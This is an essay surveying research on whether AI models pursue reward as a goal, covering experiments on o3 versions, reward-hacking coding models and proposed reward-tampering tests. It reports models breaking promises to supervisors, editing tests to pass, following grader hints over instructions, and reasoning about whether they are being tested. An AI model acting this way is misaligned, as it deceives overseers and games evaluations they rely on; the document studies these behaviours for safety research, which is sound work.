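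Other models learned to avoid the shortcut. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash reflected on their past attempts and received a one-bit warning of danger. Both models raised their hidden score in Absent Supervisor from 17 to 41 and came to treat the high reward as a trap. This is evidence against these models having a strong goal about their reward signal, although presumably no earlier training run had rewarded them for taking the shortcut.

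Some models in Çağatan and Zhao's study misunderstood what was in their world. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook a tile that could shut it down for an item to collect, so it walked straight onto the tile and got an excellent hidden score for not resisting shutdown. Some of the smaller models mistook water for the goal and headed into it. An agent's concepts can therefore determine how safe it looks, but the experiment didn't replace those concepts to see what the agent would then pursue. In one of the worlds, the obstacles move between training and testing, but the kinds of objects, such as lava, stay the same.

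### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better way to distinguish a goal from a habit is to change what an agent believes earns reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning.

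They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one coding style, such as single quotes, and the company's leaders preferred the opposite. The other set swapped these preferences. The preferences had to conflict because a model taught only the grader's preference might attribute it to everyone else. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behave, so the models had no example to imitate.

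Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
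| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described the company's leaders as having the opposite preference. Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version's rate was already close to the 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so it had been acting as if only the completed task counted.

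In the tests of coding style, the influence of the grader's preferences also grew during training on average across 14 sets of tasks, although the trend was weak or uncertain in some sets. There was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leaders.

Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the original gpt-oss-120b, swapping the preferences in the documents shifted one feature of its coding style by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference. In the version that had learned to cheat, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to edit them.

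### More than a habit

A fixed habit can't explain why two copies of the same model do opposite things after reading different documents about the grader. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a post on LessWrong, draws the same distinction between reflexes that reward has instilled and a flexible pursuit of reward that adapts to new evidence. Many chatbots' annoying verbal tics look like reflexes, because they persist even after a user objects and the chatbot acknowledges the objection. A model that tries one way to hack a test, learns from its failure and tries another is pursuing a goal.

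Another experiment with o3 gives evidence that it pursues reward. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model received an instruction and a conflicting hint about what would earn reward. It followed the hint more often late in training than early on. Even when the hint was written in an obscure, very hard-to-read programming language, the late version decoded and followed it. It's difficult to see how a simple habit could produce that behavior.

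But a schemer, which seeks reward only to serve some other goal, would behave in the same way, so Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish it from a model that wants reward for its own sake. The post about the toy environment concludes that "we can't tell what it is". *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that by the end of this training, the model's reasoning about its testers was sometimes so elaborate that it was unclear whether the model thought it was in training.

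Whether a model pursues reward also seems to depend on context. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The LessWrong post reports that its author used that model almost every day and hardly ever saw it cheat. Some commenters report regular cheating in ordinary coding, and one suspects that long runs without supervision are the main cause. A model that pursues reward only in some situations may have several competing motives, rather than one goal that has replaced the others.

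The o3 experiments also concern a grader's approval rather than a number that the model reads. Højmark and colleagues point out that this approval is undefined when there is no grader, much as reward may stop after deployment.

### The missing experiment

The invented documents changed what the models believed about the grader but not the models' ontology. The models could already represent graders, company leaders and promises, and only had to learn who preferred what. In de Blanc's terms, this is closer to learning that someone left a window open than to replacing classical physics with quantum physics.

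O3's tendency to follow the grader increased as it learned, as the argument about drift predicts. Its representations may also have changed considerably between the early and late versions, but the experiment didn't measure changes in ontology. A simpler explanation is Redwood Research's point that training can reinforce a single goal in every task.

Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to represent graders, users and developers, and to represent them more clearly as it becomes more capable. If they are right, a goal about what developers want should be roughly as likely to survive learning as a goal about what the grader wants. They also consider the possibility that much more reinforcement learning could change a model's concepts so much that ordinary documents no longer match them. Their method might then fail on the models where the argument about drift most needs testing.

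A literature search found no experiment that replaced an agent's representation of its environment and then measured which of its goals persisted. The closest research is on goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that happens to match the intended one during training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses a game in which a coin is always at the far right during training, and the agent ignores the coin when it appears elsewhere in testing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds similar failures in gridworlds, and shows that they are less likely when training concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In both papers, the environment changes, but the agent need not change how it represents the environment.

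A direct test could use agents that plan with a learned world model and can see their own reward. Researchers would first train them to pursue something in the world, then replace the world model with one that predicts the same percepts from different hidden states. A comparison group would keep its old model and receive the same amount of further training. If changing the world model pushes agents towards their reward signal, the agents with new models should tamper with that signal more often than the comparison group, and the difference should grow with each replacement.

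The test would also need some agents whose goal is easy to rebind, such as standing at the right end of de Blanc's corridor. If only the agents with hard-to-rebind goals began tampering with their reward, designers could prevent it by choosing goals that are easy to rebind or by improving how agents rebind them.
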